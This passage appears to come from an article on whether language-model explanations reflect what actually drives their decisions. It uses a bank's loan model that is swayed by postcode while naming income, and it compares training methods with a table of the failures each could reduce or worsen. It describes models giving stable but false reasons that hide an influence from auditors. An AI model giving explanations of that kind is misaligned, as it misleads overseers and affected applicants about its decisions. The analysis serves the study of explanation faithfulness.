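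They tested answers rather than explanations, but the same thing could happen to the bank. Its model named income more often under one wording of the auditor's question than under the other. Rewarding the model for giving the same reason under both wordings could make it name income every time. None of the replies would mention the postcode, and the auditor would have lost a sign that the explanations were unreliable. A reward based on whether changing the postcode changes the model's decision would count the same replies as wrong.

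### Which failure does each method address?

| Method | Failure it could reduce | Failure it could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Post-hoc coherence, though no prompt helped reliably | Cross-prompt inconsistency, if departments use different prompts |
| Rewarding mentions that match effects | Post-hoc coherence, and length illusion because irrelevant mentions lose the reward | Post-hoc coherence about influences that nobody tested |
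| Training on what would change the answer | Post-hoc coherence, for influences that the questioner names | Post-hoc coherence, if behaviour drifts too far from the training explanations |
| Matching the inputs behind answer and explanation | Post-hoc coherence | Post-hoc coherence, if a hidden factor shapes the text but goes unmentioned |
| Training for shorter reasoning | Length illusion | Cross-prompt inconsistency, if less stable decisions come with less stable reasons |
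| Rewarding agreement alone | Cross-prompt inconsistency | Post-hoc coherence, by making a false reason stable |

The entries for length illusion are the most speculative, because none of these experiments tested whether readers got a more accurate idea of what an explanation had left out. Training a model to disclose hidden influences could even make readers too trusting. If the bank announced that it had done this, a loan officer might take an explanation that didn't mention the postcode as proof that the postcode hadn't affected the decision, even if the training had covered only inserted adverbs.
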